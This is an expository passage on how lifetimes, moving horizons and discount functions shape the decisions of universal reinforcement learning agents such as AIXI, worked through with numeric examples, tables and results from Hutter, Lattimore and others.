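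0.1 · n + 0.9 · 0.6 · (n − 1) = 0.64n − 0.54.

This is more than 0.6n only if n is at least 14. An agent with m = 13 is therefore right never to try the second lever, and an agent with m = 14 is right to try it in its first cycle. In 2000, Hutter expected most or all problems of balancing exploration against known rewards to vanish with a large enough horizon, a general enough prior, or both. Later work on the dogmatic prior showed that on some machines these problems remain even with both.

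In some environments, the lifetime hardly matters if the agent already knows the environment. Hutter considers environments made up of independent episodes, such as a series of chess games, each at most l cycles long. An agent that knows the environment and looks at least l cycles ahead takes the same actions however much further it looks. The lifetime can still matter to an agent that has to learn the environment, because what it learns in one episode is useful in later ones. For example, each pull of a lever is an episode of one cycle, yet the agent's first pull depended on m.

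### Waiting for the last cycle

Designers usually don't know the lifetime m in advance, partly because they decide how long to run an agent by looking at how well it performs. They therefore have to guess m. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives an example in which the outcome depends entirely on that guess.

In each cycle the agent can wait or act. Waiting gives no reward. If the agent first acts in cycle k, it receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k and nothing afterwards. The reward is 0 for first acting in cycle 1, 1/2 in cycle 2, and 0.9 in cycle 10. Since (k − 1)/k = 1 − 1/k, each further cycle of waiting raises the reward, but it never reaches 1.

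An agent that knows these rules and has a lifetime of m gets the most reward by acting in cycle m, the last one that counts.

| Lifetime m | Cycle in which the agent acts | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.999999 |
| No limit | Never | 0 |

For each finite m, the agent earns as much as any agent could in m cycles. It accepts very long delays for very small gains because its definition does not penalize delay. For example, waiting from cycle 10 to cycle 1,000 adds only 0.099.

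A wrong guess can lose the agent a lot of reward. If the designer sets m to 1,000 and switches the agent off after 500 cycles, the agent gets no reward. If the designer sets m to 10 and the agent runs for 1,000 cycles, it loses only 0.099. With the two levers, however, a low guess is the worse mistake. An agent with m = 13 ignores the second lever, and if it is still running after cycle 13, its rule gives every action a value of zero and it chooses arbitrarily. An agent with m = 1,000 that stops after 13 cycles loses only 0.02 on average by trying the second lever.

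The last row of the table follows from the others, because in any given cycle, an agent whose lifetime extends past that cycle waits. As m grows without limit, the rewards in the table approach 1, but the limiting policy waits in every cycle and earns 0. An infinite lifetime has no best policy here, because whenever the agent acts, it would have earned more by acting one cycle later. Discounting can prevent this by reducing the value of later rewards.

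Hutter's 2003 exposition has a similar example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", in which each cycle is one day. A day of work gives a reward of 0 and a day of holiday gives 1, but the agent must work for √l days in a row to earn l days of holiday. The best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 off if the lifetime is 110 days, and to work for 100 and then take 10,000 off if it is 10,100 days. Splitting the work into shorter periods gives less reward. Over a lifetime of m days, an agent that keeps working for two days and resting for four gets a total reward of only two thirds of m. The best first working period grows with m, and an immortal agent works forever without taking a holiday.

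Good policies for an infinite life exist in this environment. For example, the agent could work for 1 day and rest for 1, work for 2 and rest for 4, work for 3 and rest for 9, and so on, and its average reward would approach 1. The problem arises from taking the limit of the finite plans, each of which puts all the work first.

The agent in these examples knows the rules from the start. Hutter thought that AIXI would discover the holiday rule after trying both actions for a while, and would then probably fail in the same way. AIXI couldn't learn the rules of the first example by trial and error, because acting once uses up the only reward.

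### A horizon that moves with the agent

A designer who doesn't know the lifetime could instead make the agent look a fixed number of cycles, h, ahead. In cycle k, it counts the rewards from cycle k to cycle k + h − 1. Chess programs often work like this, because searching to the end of the game would take too long.

With h = 2, the agent in the waiting example compares three plans in each cycle:

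| Plan | Reward it counts in cycle k | In cycle 2 | In cycle 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | (k − 1)/k | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Wait, then act | k/(k + 1) | 0.667 | 0.909 |
| Wait twice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second plan is always the best, so the agent waits and intends to act in the next cycle. By then its horizon has moved on by one cycle, and the same comparison leads it to wait again, so it never acts and never earns anything.

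A larger h doesn't help. The agent's best plan is then to act in the last cycle it can see, which is always h − 1 cycles away, so it never acts. An agent with h = 1 does better if it happens to wait in cycle 1, when both actions give no reward, because it then acts in cycle 2 and gets a reward of 1/2.

The agent with an infinite lifetime also earns nothing, because it never plans to act. The agent with a moving horizon does plan to act in every cycle but changes its mind in the next, which makes it time-inconsistent. Everitt and colleagues attribute such inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions.

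*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses an almost identical environment as an example of the worst behaviour that time inconsistency can cause. It adds that serious cases seem rare in game-playing programs, presumably because most strategic games don't reward delay in this way. This explains why moving horizons work well in chess, but a universal agent has to cope with environments that do reward delay.

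The agent could try to predict its later choices correctly. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009), which studies investment decisions, explains why this undermines the moving horizon. Tomorrow's choice depends on rewards up to tomorrow's horizon, one day beyond today's, so an agent that takes that choice into account might as well plan up to the later horizon. The same is true of each day after that, so the horizon keeps moving away and the agent is back to planning for an infinite life.

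### Average reward over an infinite life

Over an infinite lifetime, total reward can fail to distinguish better reward sequences from worse ones. A reward of 1 in every cycle and a reward of 1 in every second cycle both add up to infinity, but their averages (r_1 + … + r_m)/m approach 1 and 1/2 as m grows.

This limit doesn't always exist. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* describes a sequence of rewards that starts with a single 1, followed by two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. Every run is longer than all the earlier ones together, so in the long run the average keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3.

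Now suppose that the agent's first action is a choice between this sequence and a reward of 0.5 in every cycle:

| Lifetime m | Total from the doubling runs | Total from 0.5 per cycle | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 7.5 | 0.5 per cycle |
| 31 | 21 | 15.5 | Doubling runs |
| 63 | 21 | 31.5 | 0.5 per cycle |
| 127 | 85 | 63.5 | Doubling runs |

The better choice keeps changing as m grows, so making the lifetime longer never settles what the agent should do.

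Even where the limit exists, a finite delay in reward doesn't change it. An agent that receives nothing for a million cycles and 1 in every cycle after that has the same average as one that receives 1 from the start. Hutter points out that an agent in a simple repeating environment can follow any policy for the first k cycles and an optimal one afterwards without changing its average. In the waiting example, acting in cycle 10 is as good as never acting, because every policy has an average of zero. A single reward of less than 1, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

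The differential gain adds up the differences between each reward and the long-run average, so it does count early losses. For the agent that earned nothing for a million cycles, it is minus one million. It works in Markov decision processes where the agent keeps returning to one set of states, but in more general environments the sum may oscillate as the average does.

### Hutter's options for the horizon

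Hutter reviewed ways of choosing the horizon in his 2003 exposition. He wanted one that would suit every environment, so he left aside horizons tailored to a particular problem.

| Option | What the agent counts | Hutter's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | Rewards up to cycle m | Correct if m is known, but it usually isn't |
| Geometric discount | All rewards, with weights γ^t | Introduces an arbitrary time scale |
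| Horizon proportional to age | In cycle k, about the next k rewards | May be enough in practice, but limits foresight from the start |
| Universal discount | All rewards, with weights 2^(−K(t)) | His preferred discount |
| Infinite lifetime without discounting | The limit of ever longer lifetimes | Elegant, but can lead to endless waiting |
| Average reward | The long-run average | Ignores finite delays and may not exist |

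He found a horizon proportional to age appealing because people aged k years rarely seem to plan more than about k years ahead. He preferred the universal discount because it leaves the agent very far-sighted, and a designer who wants a more short-sighted agent can still get one by scaling down the later rewards.

An infinite lifetime would have other advantages. Lattimore and Hutter note that a fixed lifetime rules out any analysis of long-run behaviour, and the indifference prior makes all policies equal only if the lifetime is finite. The doubling runs show that AIXI's action may not settle as m grows, so Hutter proposed a limit that always exists:

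1. After a given history, work out the best action for every lifetime from m upwards, and put all these actions in a set.
2. Raise m. This removes the shortest lifetimes, so the set may lose actions, but it can't gain any and is never empty.
3. There are only finitely many actions, so at least one stays in the set however far m rises. Such an action is best for arbitrarily long lifetimes.
4. The agent takes any action that stays.

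This rule needs no discount or other parameter. In the choice between the doubling runs and 0.5 per cycle, both actions stay in the set, so the agent may take either. In the waiting example, only waiting stays in the set, so the rule determines the action in every cycle, but the agent still earns nothing.

### Whether a very large lifetime would be enough

Hutter suggested that the exact lifetime might not matter once it is as large and simple as 2^(2^16). This is true in independent episodes for an agent that knows the environment. But in the waiting example, an agent with that lifetime would wait for about 10^19,728 cycles. Hutter's 2003 exposition suggests 2^32, or about four billion cycles, as a typical lifetime, and the agent would still be waiting at the end of a run of that length. A huge finite lifetime avoids the mathematical problems of an infinite one, but the agent behaves the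 same as it would with an infinite lifetime for as long as anyone could watch it.

In 2000, Hutter raised a further objection to large lifetimes. He had shown that the mixture ξ closely approximates the true environment only when the agent's age is much greater than its horizon, which never happens if the horizon is enormous. An agent that plans to cycle 2^(2^16) relies mostly on predictions that no theorem supports. But he thought distant rewards might behave like random noise and influence the current action less and less. He said this could be proved for independent episodes.

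He also conjectured that AIXI with an infinite lifetime behaves correctly in environments he called weakly separable, a loose term for several conditions under which an agent might learn to do well. One condition is that the best action eventually stops changing as the lifetime grows. The holiday environment meets this condition, because in each cycle the best action is to work once the lifetime is long enough, but the agent never gets a holiday. Hutter recognised that this condition isn't enough, and suggested that the environment might violate another one because actions there can have long-delayed effects.

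Requiring the lifetime to be simple doesn't narrow it to one value either, because 1,000, one billion and 2^(2^16) all have short programs. Which of these numbers has the shortest program depends on the reference machine.

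## Discount functions and the horizons they imply

In the waiting example, an agent with an infinite lifetime never acts, because acting one cycle later would always earn more. A discount function can end this delay without setting a last cycle, because its weights γ_k shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

### An endless life with a finite total

The quadratic discount, γ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), has the weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. They are all positive, so every cycle counts. Each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so neighbouring terms cancel in the sum, and the weights from cycle k onwards add up to Γ_k = 1/k. An agent that receives a reward of 1 in every cycle therefore has a weighted total of exactly 1. The total is finite because the weights shrink quickly enough. Weights of 1/k would also shrink to zero, but their sum would grow without limit.

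A finite sum also guarantees that a best policy exists. To prove this, Lattimore and Hutter take a sequence of better and better policies and choose a subsequence whose action after each history eventually stops changing. Two policies that agree for the first n cycles can differ in weighted reward by at most Γ_{n+1}, which goes to zero, so the limiting policy achieves the value that the sequence approaches. Without discounting, this step fails in the waiting example, where policies that wait longer and longer converge to one that never acts. With summable weights, the weighted reward for acting in cycle n goes to 0 as n grows, so the agent no longer gains by waiting longer and longer.

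### Effective horizon and quasi-horizon

Hutter uses two measures of how far ahead a discounting agent looks. The effective horizon at age k is the smallest number h for which

Γ_{k+h} ≤ ½ · Γ_k.

In other words, at least half of the remaining weight lies in the next h cycles. The quasi-horizon is Γ_k/γ_k, the remaining weight divided by the weight of the current cycle. If every cycle had the same weight as the current one, this many cycles would add up to the remaining weight.

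The numbers below are for a lifetime of m = 2,000, a geometric discount with γ = 0.95 and a power discount with ε = 0.5. The near-harmonic weights start at cycle 2 because ln 1 is zero.

| Discount | Weight γ_k | Effective horizon | Age 10 | Age 1,000 | Quasi-horizon | Age 10 | Age 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | 1 up to m, then 0 | (m − k + 1)/2 | 996 | 501 | m − k + 1 | 1,991 | 1,001 |
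| Geometric | γ^k | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 14 | 14 | 1/(1 − γ) | 20 | 20 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | k | 10 | 1,000 | k + 1 | 11 | 1,001 |
| Power | k^(−1−ε) | about (2^(1/ε) − 1) · k | about 30 | about 3,000 | about k/ε | about 20 | about 2,000 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k · ln² k) | about k² | about 80 | about a million | about k · ln k | about 24 | about 6,900 |

The agent with a geometric discount looks about 14 cycles ahead at every age, because Γ_{k+h}/Γ_k = γ^h for every k. The agent with a quadratic discount looks ahead about as many cycles as it has lived. With the near-harmonic discount, the distance the agent looks ahead grows roughly with the square of its age.

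The earlier example of the two levers, a known one that pays 0.6 and an untried one with a 0.1 chance of always paying 1, shows what the quasi-horizon measures. From age k onwards, keeping to the known lever is worth 0.6 · Γ_k. Trying the other lever once and then keeping the better one is worth

0.1 · Γ_k + 0.9 · 0.6 · (Γ_k − γ_k) = 0.64 · Γ_k − 0.54 · γ_k.

Trying the second lever now is better than never trying it if Γ_k/γ_k is greater than 13.5. This is the same condition as the requirement that an agent with a fixed lifetime have at least 14 cycles left. For a geometric discount, γ must be above about 0.926. An agent with γ = 0.92 never tries the second lever, while one with γ = 0.93 tries it in its first cycle.

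Under the quadratic discount, the quasi-horizon passes 13.5 at age 13, but the agent gains more by exploring later. Trying the other lever in cycle j adds 0.04 · Γ_j − 0.54 · γ_j to its weighted total, which is largest, and equal, at j = 25 and j = 26. The agent therefore uses the known lever while its early rewards carry most of the weight, and tries the other one in cycle 25 or 26.

### The waiting example with a discount

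Under a geometric discount, the reward of (k − 1)/k for first acting in cycle k is worth γ^k · (k − 1)/k. Waiting one more cycle is better if

γ · k/(k + 1) > (k − 1)/k, which simplifies to k² < 1/(1 − γ).

The agent therefore acts in the first cycle whose square is at least its quasi-horizon, 1/(1 − γ). With the quadratic discount, acting in cycle 2 is worth 1/6 · 1/2 = 1/12, acting in cycle 3 is worth 1/12 · 2/3 = 1/18, and acting in later cycles is worth less.

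| Discount | Cycle in which the agent acts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 32 | 0.969 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99999 | 317 | 0.997 |
| Quadratic | 2 | 0.5 |

Every agent in the table eventually acts, but the discount determines when. For any cycle from the second onwards, some value of γ makes the agent act in that cycle. As γ approaches 1, the agent waits longer and longer, as it did when its lifetime grew. The designer still has to make an arbitrary choice, now of γ or a curve instead of m.

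Hutter wrote in 2006 that the apparent absence of an arbitrary lifetime or horizon in geometric discounting "is an illusion", because the rewards within the effective horizon dominate the value. For every horizon, some task needs a longer one. An effective horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

Discounting still improves the agent's behaviour here. An agent with a lifetime of 1,000 waits until the end, while an agent with γ = 0.999 acts in cycle 32, even though its quasi-horizon is also 1,000. By acting earlier, the discounting agent gives up only about 0.03 of the reward. A bad guess about the time scale does less harm in this example because discounting gives the agent a reason to avoid delay.

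The power discounts, which include the quadratic one apart from small corrections, come closest to having no time scale. Multiplying every cycle number by 10 changes all weights of the form k^(−1−ε) by the same factor, so the agent's preferences stay the same. Hutter recommends the quadratic discount for this reason. The designer still has to choose ε, which sets the ratio of foresight to age. At cycle k, the agent looks about k cycles ahead with ε = 1, about 3k with ε = 0.5 and about 1,023k with ε = 0.1.

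Under the quadratic discount, the agent's age also matters. If the agent starts the waiting game after 1,000 cycles of other activity, it acts in the 23rd cycle of the game instead of the second and earns 0.957 instead of 0.5. Under a geometric discount, the agent acts at the same point in the game at any age.

### When an agent keeps to its plans

A designer might want to change the discount as the agent ages, perhaps by raising γ. To find out which changes are safe, Lattimore and Hutter let the agent have a different list of weights at every age. Write d^k_t for the weight that the agent gives at age k to the reward of cycle t. At age k, it maximises the expected value of

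d^k_k · r_k + d^k_{k+1} · r_{k+1} + d^k_{k+2} · r_{k+2} + …

The agent is time-consistent if, in every environment, its later choices agree with its earlier plans. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this happens exactly when, for each age k, there is a number α_k such that

d^k_t = α_k · d^1_t for every t ≥ k.

So each later list of weights must be the remaining part, or tail, of the first list, multiplied by a constant. One direction of the proof follows because multiplying all weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best.

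For the other direction, consider an environment with two options, a reward r in cycle s or a reward r′ in a later cycle t. At age k, the agent prefers the earlier reward if d^k_s · r is greater than d^k_t · r′, so its choice depends on the ratio of the two weights. If this ratio differs between age 1 and age k, we can choose r and r′ so that the agent prefers one option at age 1 and the other at age k. A consistent agent must therefore keep the ratio between every pair of future weights the same as it ages.

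All the discounts in the table of horizons pass this test because each cycle's weight stays the same as the agent ages. The moving horizon fails because the weight of a cycle beyond the horizon later changes from 0 to 1.

A discount is called sliding if the weight of a reward depends only on its delay, t − k. Suppose the weights for delays of 0, 1 and 2 cycles are D_0, D_1 and D_2. At age 1, cycles 2 and 3 have the weights D_1 and D_2, and at age 2 they have the weights D_0 and D_1. Consistency requires the ratio of the two weights to be the same at both ages, so D_2/D_1 = D_1/D_0, and the same argument applies to longer delays. Each weight is therefore the previous one times a fixed number, which makes the discount geometric. The economist Robert Strotz proved this in 1955 for continuous time, and Lattimore and Hutter derive it for cycles as a special case of their theorem.

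### A preference reversal

A sliding hyperbolic discount gives a reward t − k cycles away the weight 1/(1 + κ(t − k)). Economists use it to model people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but change their minds when the $100 is available immediately. With κ = 1 and one cycle per day, the values are:

| Days until the $100 | Value of $100 | Value of $110 one day later | Preferred option |
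|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 | $110 |
| 9 | 100/10 = 10 | 110/11 = 10 | Neither |
| 0 | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 | $100 |

Until the $100 is nine days away, the agent plans to wait for the $110. It then switches to the $100, even though nothing unexpected has happened. A geometric agent would never switch, because it would compare 100 with 110γ on every day.

An agent with a hyperbolic discount curve would keep to its plan if it fixed the weights on day 0 and kept them. On day 30 it would still compare 100/31 with 110/32 and wait for the $110. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, use hyperbolic discounts in this way. They note that the best action then depends on the time as well as the state of the environment, and that an earlier method went wrong because it used the same policy at all times. In their tests on Atari games, the time-dependent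 policy performed better. AIXI needs no such change, because its policy depends on the whole history, and the length of the history gives the current cycle.

Small inconsistencies in discounting do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the value an agent loses by changing its plans, measured by its first list of weights. The bound adds up the differences between the lists it uses at different ages, so rounding errors in a geometric discount cannot cause a large loss. Cutting off a consistent discount after enough cycles is also fairly safe. In the waiting example, an agent with γ = 0.9 that looks only two cycles ahead still acts in cycle 4, whereas an agent with the same moving horizon and no discount never acts.

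### An agent that knows it is inconsistent

An agent that expects to change its mind can plan for it. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent as a series of players, one for each cycle. Each player chooses one action and judges the outcome by the discount weights for their own age. The agent follows a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy under which no player could do better, after any history, by changing only their own action.

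In their example, at age 1 the agent gives the first three cycles weights of 2, 1 and 2. At age 2, it gives the second and third cycles weights of 3 and 1. It first chooses between stopping and continuing, and if it continues, it has another choice in cycle 2. The rewards here are larger than 1, but only their relative sizes matter.

| Course of action | Rewards | Value at age 1 | Value of the remaining rewards at age 2 |
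|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Continue, then take the quick reward | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then take the late reward | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

An agent that assumes it will follow its plan continues because it expects a value of 9. In cycle 2, however, it prefers the quick reward, so it ends up with 5 by its original weights. An agent that predicts this choice stops at once and gets 8.

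Lattimore and Hutter prove that such an equilibrium always exists for summable weights, but there may be several. In their version of the waiting example, acting in cycle k earns a reward of k/(k + 1). If the agent looks two cycles ahead without discounting, one equilibrium is to act in every odd cycle and the other in every even cycle. In the first, the agent acts immediately and gets 1/2, and in the second it waits once and gets 2/3. Both avoid endless waiting. The player in cycle 1 would prefer the second, but the theory has no general rule for choosing between equilibria. The agent also has to know in advance its weights at every later age. Lattimore and Hutter see the lack of a unique answer as another reason to use a consistent discount from the start.

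### Simulations of three discounts

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues tested geometric, hyperbolic and power discounts in a small simulated environment. Their agent, AIμ, knows the true environment, so differences in behaviour cannot come from learning. It plans by simulating possible futures up to 10 cycles ahead, or 7 for the power discount.

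The agent has two actions. One gives a reward of 4 almost every time. The other gives nothing until the agent has taken it six times in a row, and then gives 1,000. Over 200 cycles, an agent that always takes the small reward receives 792, and one that always works towards the large reward receives 33,000.

| Discount | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ from 0.1 to 0.4 | Always takes the small reward |
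| Geometric | γ = 0.5 | Switches erratically |
| Geometric | γ from 0.6 to 1 | Always works towards the large reward |
| Sliding hyperbolic | κ from 1 to 1.6 | Always takes the small reward |
| Sliding hyperbolic | κ = 1.8 | Takes the small reward, but plans to start on the large one in the next cycle |
| Sliding hyperbolic | κ from 2 to 3 | Always works towards the large reward |
| Power, k^(−β) | β = 1.01 | Changes from the small reward to the large one |

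At κ = 1.8, the agent made the same plan in all 200 cycles and never carried it out. Lamont and colleagues call this eternal procrastination. They found no inconsistent actions under geometric or power discounting, as the theory predicts.

With the power discount, the agent took only small rewards for about 100 cycles. It then began to alternate between collecting the large reward and going back to the small one for a few cycles. The periods of small rewards became shorter until the agent worked only for the large reward. Lamont and colleagues attribute this change to the agent's growing effective horizon. The agent's total reward was 15,412.

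The power discount in the paper doesn't fully explain the timing. With weights of k^(−1.01), a reward of 1,000 in cycle 6 is worth about 164 at the start, while six small rewards are together worth about 10, so the agent should have worked for the large reward from the beginning. The hyperbolic results are also puzzling, because a larger κ should make the agent more short-sighted, not less. The planning method or the code may have contributed to both results. The simulations illustrate procrastination and a change of policy with age, but they are weak evidence about the settings at which these occur.

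### A discount based on Kolmogorov complexity

Hutter's preferred option, the universal discount, has no adjustable parameter. It gives cycle k the weight

γ_k = 2^(−K(k)).

The weights add up to at most one for the same reason that the universal prior's weights do. Very late cycles can still have substantial weight if their numbers are easy to describe, such as cycle 2^(2^16), so the agent is extremely far-sighted.

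In fact, no computable function can serve as an upper limit on its effective horizon:

1. Suppose a computable function f were such a limit. Start at n_0 = 1 and jump ahead repeatedly, with n_{i+1} = n_i + f(n_i).
2. Each jump covers at least one effective horizon, so it at least halves the remaining weight. After i jumps, the remaining weight is at most 2^(−i).
3. A program can compute n_i from i by following the jumps, so K(n_i) is at most K(i) plus a constant, which is at most 2 · log₂ i plus another constant. The weight of cycle n_i alone is therefore at least some fixed fraction of 1/i².
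4. For large i, any fixed fraction of 1/i² is greater than 2^(−i). A single cycle would then have more weight than all the remaining cycles together, including itself, which is impossible.

The formula contains no γ or ε, but K depends on the reference machine. The earlier machine V prints one built-in string for the program 0 and otherwise runs U. If that string is the number one million, cycle 1,000,000 has a weight of 1/2 on V, and every other cycle has half the weight it had on U, which is at most 1/4. In the waiting example, acting in cycle 1,000,000 is then worth almost 1/2 and acting in any other cycle is worth less than 1/4, so the agent waits until cycle 1,000,000. With a different number built in, it would wait until that cycle instead.

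The invariance theorem limits how much the weights can differ between two machines, but the limit is too loose to determine when the agent acts. With the universal discount, choosing a time scale is therefore part of choosing a reference machine. A natural machine would settle both choices, but attempts to find one have failed.

### A limit on total reward

Legg and Hutter removed the discount function from their intelligence score, and the formula contains no lifetime either. They define value as the expected sum of all rewards, which is always finite because they allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, whatever the agent does.

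The discount is now built into the environments. An environment that gives a reward of 1 in every cycle exceeds the limit on total reward, but we can bring it within the limit by multiplying its rewards by weights that add up to at most 1. There are many ways to do this. The reward in cycle k could be 2^(−k) or 1/(k(k+1)), or it could be 1 in cycle 1,000,000 and 0 in every other cycle. These are different environments with different programs, and each has its own weight in the universal prior.

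An agent that doesn't know which version of the environment it is in averages over all of them. For every k, one version gives reward only in cycle k, and describing it takes at most K(k) bits plus a constant more than describing the original environment. The average therefore gives the reward of cycle k a weight of at least a fixed fraction of 2^(−K(k)), which is the universal discount. Legg and Hutter's method thus also makes the agent's time preference depend on the reference machine, although the agent can revise that preference as rewards rule out some of the versions.

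The limit on total reward also doesn't stop endless waiting. The waiting example gives a single reward of less than 1, so it already satisfies the limit. An agent that knows it is in this environment still gains by waiting one more cycle, so there is no best policy. A finite total is enough to define the value of every policy, but the agent will act only if later rewards count for less.

Lattimore and Hutter call the approach elegant because environments can express much more complicated preferences about timing than a list of weights can. They add that a discount function lets whoever controls the agent explicitly adjust how short-sighted it is. Without one, the controller would have to change the prior or the class of environments to get the same effect.

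## Discounting as a belief about an unknown lifetime

A discount function sets how short-sighted an agent is, but the mathematics gives little reason to prefer one function to another. A designer who doesn't know how long the agent will run could weight each reward by the probability that the agent will still be running when it arrives. Later rewards then count for less because the agent may have stopped by then.

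### From a random lifetime to a discount

Let T be the last cycle in which the agent runs. Suppose T is random and independent of everything the agent does and observes, and the designer wants to maximize the expected sum of undiscounted rewards through cycle T. We can derive a discount function from these assumptions in three steps.

1. Imagine that the interaction continues forever, and multiply each reward r_t by 1 if T ≥ t and by 0 otherwise. The sum over all cycles is what the agent actually collects.
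2. The expected value of this sum is the sum of the expected values of its terms.
3. T is independent of the rewards, so the expected value of each term is P(T ≥ t) · E[r_t].

Hence

E[r_1 + … + r_T] = Σ_t P(T ≥ t) · E[r_t].

This is the expected discounted reward of an agent that never stops, with the discount γ_t = P(T ≥ t).

The equivalence is well known in operations research. *Death and Discounting* (Adam Shwartz) describes the discount factor as a model of a random time horizon. *Markov Decision Processes on Borel Spaces with Total Cost and Random Horizon* (Cruz-Suárez, Ilhuicatzi-Roldán and Montes-de-Oca, 2013) uses the general version, in which the discount factor varies over time. *Markov Decision Processes with Random Horizon* (Iida and Mori, 1996) points out that there may then be no best strategy that ignores the agent's age.

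The probabilities P(T ≥ t) sum to the expected lifetime, so requiring a discount to have a finite sum means requiring the expected lifetime to be finite. An agent that updates on its own survival is also time-consistent. Once it has reached cycle k, its probability of reaching a later cycle t is γ_t/γ_k, so its new weights are the old ones multiplied by a constant, which is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency.

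We can also turn a discount into a belief about the lifetime T. If the weights γ_t never increase and they tend to zero, we can scale them so that γ_1 = 1 and set P(T = t) = γ_t − γ_{t+1}. This doesn't work for Hutter's universal discount, 2^(−K(t)), because it gives more weight to cycle 2^20 than to most of the cycles just before it, and an agent can't be more likely to reach cycle 2^20 than to reach an earlier one.

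We can't infer a designer's beliefs about an agent's lifetime from the discount alone, because the designer may prefer early rewards for other reasons. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Discount Factors and Random Horizon* (Ilhuicatzi-Roldán, Cruz-Suárez and Chávez-Rodríguez, 2017) studies problems with both a discount and a random end. If the two are independent, each reward's weight is its discount multiplied by the probability of survival. A factor of 0.95 per cycle could therefore reflect a 5 per cent risk of ending in each cycle, or pure impatience with no risk.

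### What the usual discounts assume about survival

A fixed lifetime m corresponds to certainty that T = m. A geometric discount corresponds to a constant risk of 1 − γ that each cycle is the last. With γ = 0.95, the risk is 5 per cent in every cycle, so the agent learns nothing from surviving about how long it has left.

The quasi-horizon Γ_k/γ_k also has a simple meaning. Dividing each weight by γ_k gives

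Γ_k/γ_k = Σ_{t ≥ k} P(T ≥ t | T ≥ k) = E[T − k + 1 | T ≥ k].

The quasi-horizon is the expected number of cycles left, counting the present one. In the two-lever example, trying the unknown lever was worthwhile if the quasi-horizon was above 13.5. The agent should therefore try it if it expects more than 13.5 cycles to remain, whether or not it knows exactly when they will end.

Uncertainty about the end matters more in the waiting example, where it explains why the agent with a lifetime of 1,000 waited until the end while the one with γ = 0.999 acted in cycle 32. By then, waiting one more cycle would have raised its reward by 0.00095, but the 0.1 per cent risk of its lifetime ending before it collected the reward would have lowered that reward by 0.00097 on average.

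### A constant risk of unknown size

Now suppose the agent faces the same risk h in every cycle but doesn't know what h is. If its prior over h has the density 2h between 0 and 1, we can derive the quadratic discount. For a known h, the probability of reaching cycle t is (1 − h)^(t−1). Averaging over the prior gives

P(T ≥ t) = ∫ 2h · (1 − h)^(t−1) dh = 2 · (1/t − 1/(t+1)) = 2/(t(t+1)).

These are the quadratic weights multiplied by two, which doesn't affect any choice.

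The prior gives more weight to high values of the risk h, so the agent initially expects a lifetime of only two cycles. Each cycle it survives is evidence that h is low. By Bayes' rule, the density of h at age k is proportional to h · (1 − h)^(k−1), and its mean is 2/(k + 2).

| Age k | Known 5% risk: chance that this cycle is the last | Known 5% risk: expected cycles left | Unknown risk: chance that this cycle is the last | Unknown risk: expected cycles left |
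|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 | 67% | 2 |
| 10 | 5% | 20 | 17% | 11 |
| 100 | 5% | 20 | 2% | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 20 | 0.2% | 1,001 |

The horizon of the quadratic discount grows with age because the agent is learning about a fixed risk, although the risk itself never changes.

An average of two geometric discounts works the same way. Suppose the factor is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.99. After the agent survives 20 cycles, the probability that it is 0.99 has risen from 50 to 87 per cent. The agent has one goal and doesn't know which risk it faces, though it may seem to have both short-term and long-term goals. Shwartz makes this point about combinations of discounted costs, which generally represent partial information rather than several time scales.

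In biology, Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used an unknown risk to explain why people's discount rates fall as the delay grows. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, explains the basic idea with an offer that has a 60 per cent chance of being honoured, which should be worth 60 per cent of an immediate reward. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, work in continuous time and use a gamma distribution, with parameters α and β, as the prior over the risk. The probability of surviving until time t is then

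S(t) = 1/(1 + t/β)^α,

and the expected risk after surviving that long is α/(β + t). With α = 1, this is the hyperbolic curve from the example of $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days.

An unknown risk explains the shape of that curve, but it doesn't justify changing one's mind about the $110. With β = 1, a person who has survived 30 days has a 31/32 chance of surviving one more, so the $110 is still worth about $107. The reversal happens only if the person goes back to the original prior on day 30, as though surviving the month were no evidence about the risk. An agent with a moving horizon makes a similar mistake. In every cycle it acts as if it had the same number of cycles left, however often this turns out to be wrong.

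The prior over h is a new choice that can be made badly. A uniform prior makes very small risks so probable that the expected lifetime is infinite, even though it seems the most neutral. It gives P(T ≥ t) = 1/t, and these weights have an infinite sum. Schultheis and colleagues find the same boundary in continuous time, where the value is finite for bounded rewards if α is above 1 and can be infinite otherwise. More generally, a prior density of (1 + ε) · h^ε gives weights nearly proportional to t^(−1−ε), the power discount. So ε, which sets the ratio of foresight to age, also sets how much probability the prior gives to tiny risks.

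So treating a discount as a belief about an unknown lifetime restates the agent's dependence on its lifetime but doesn't remove it. This still helps with a real machine, because a designer can estimate the risk that it will stop running from how long similar machines have run, but the definition of a universal agent provides no such data.

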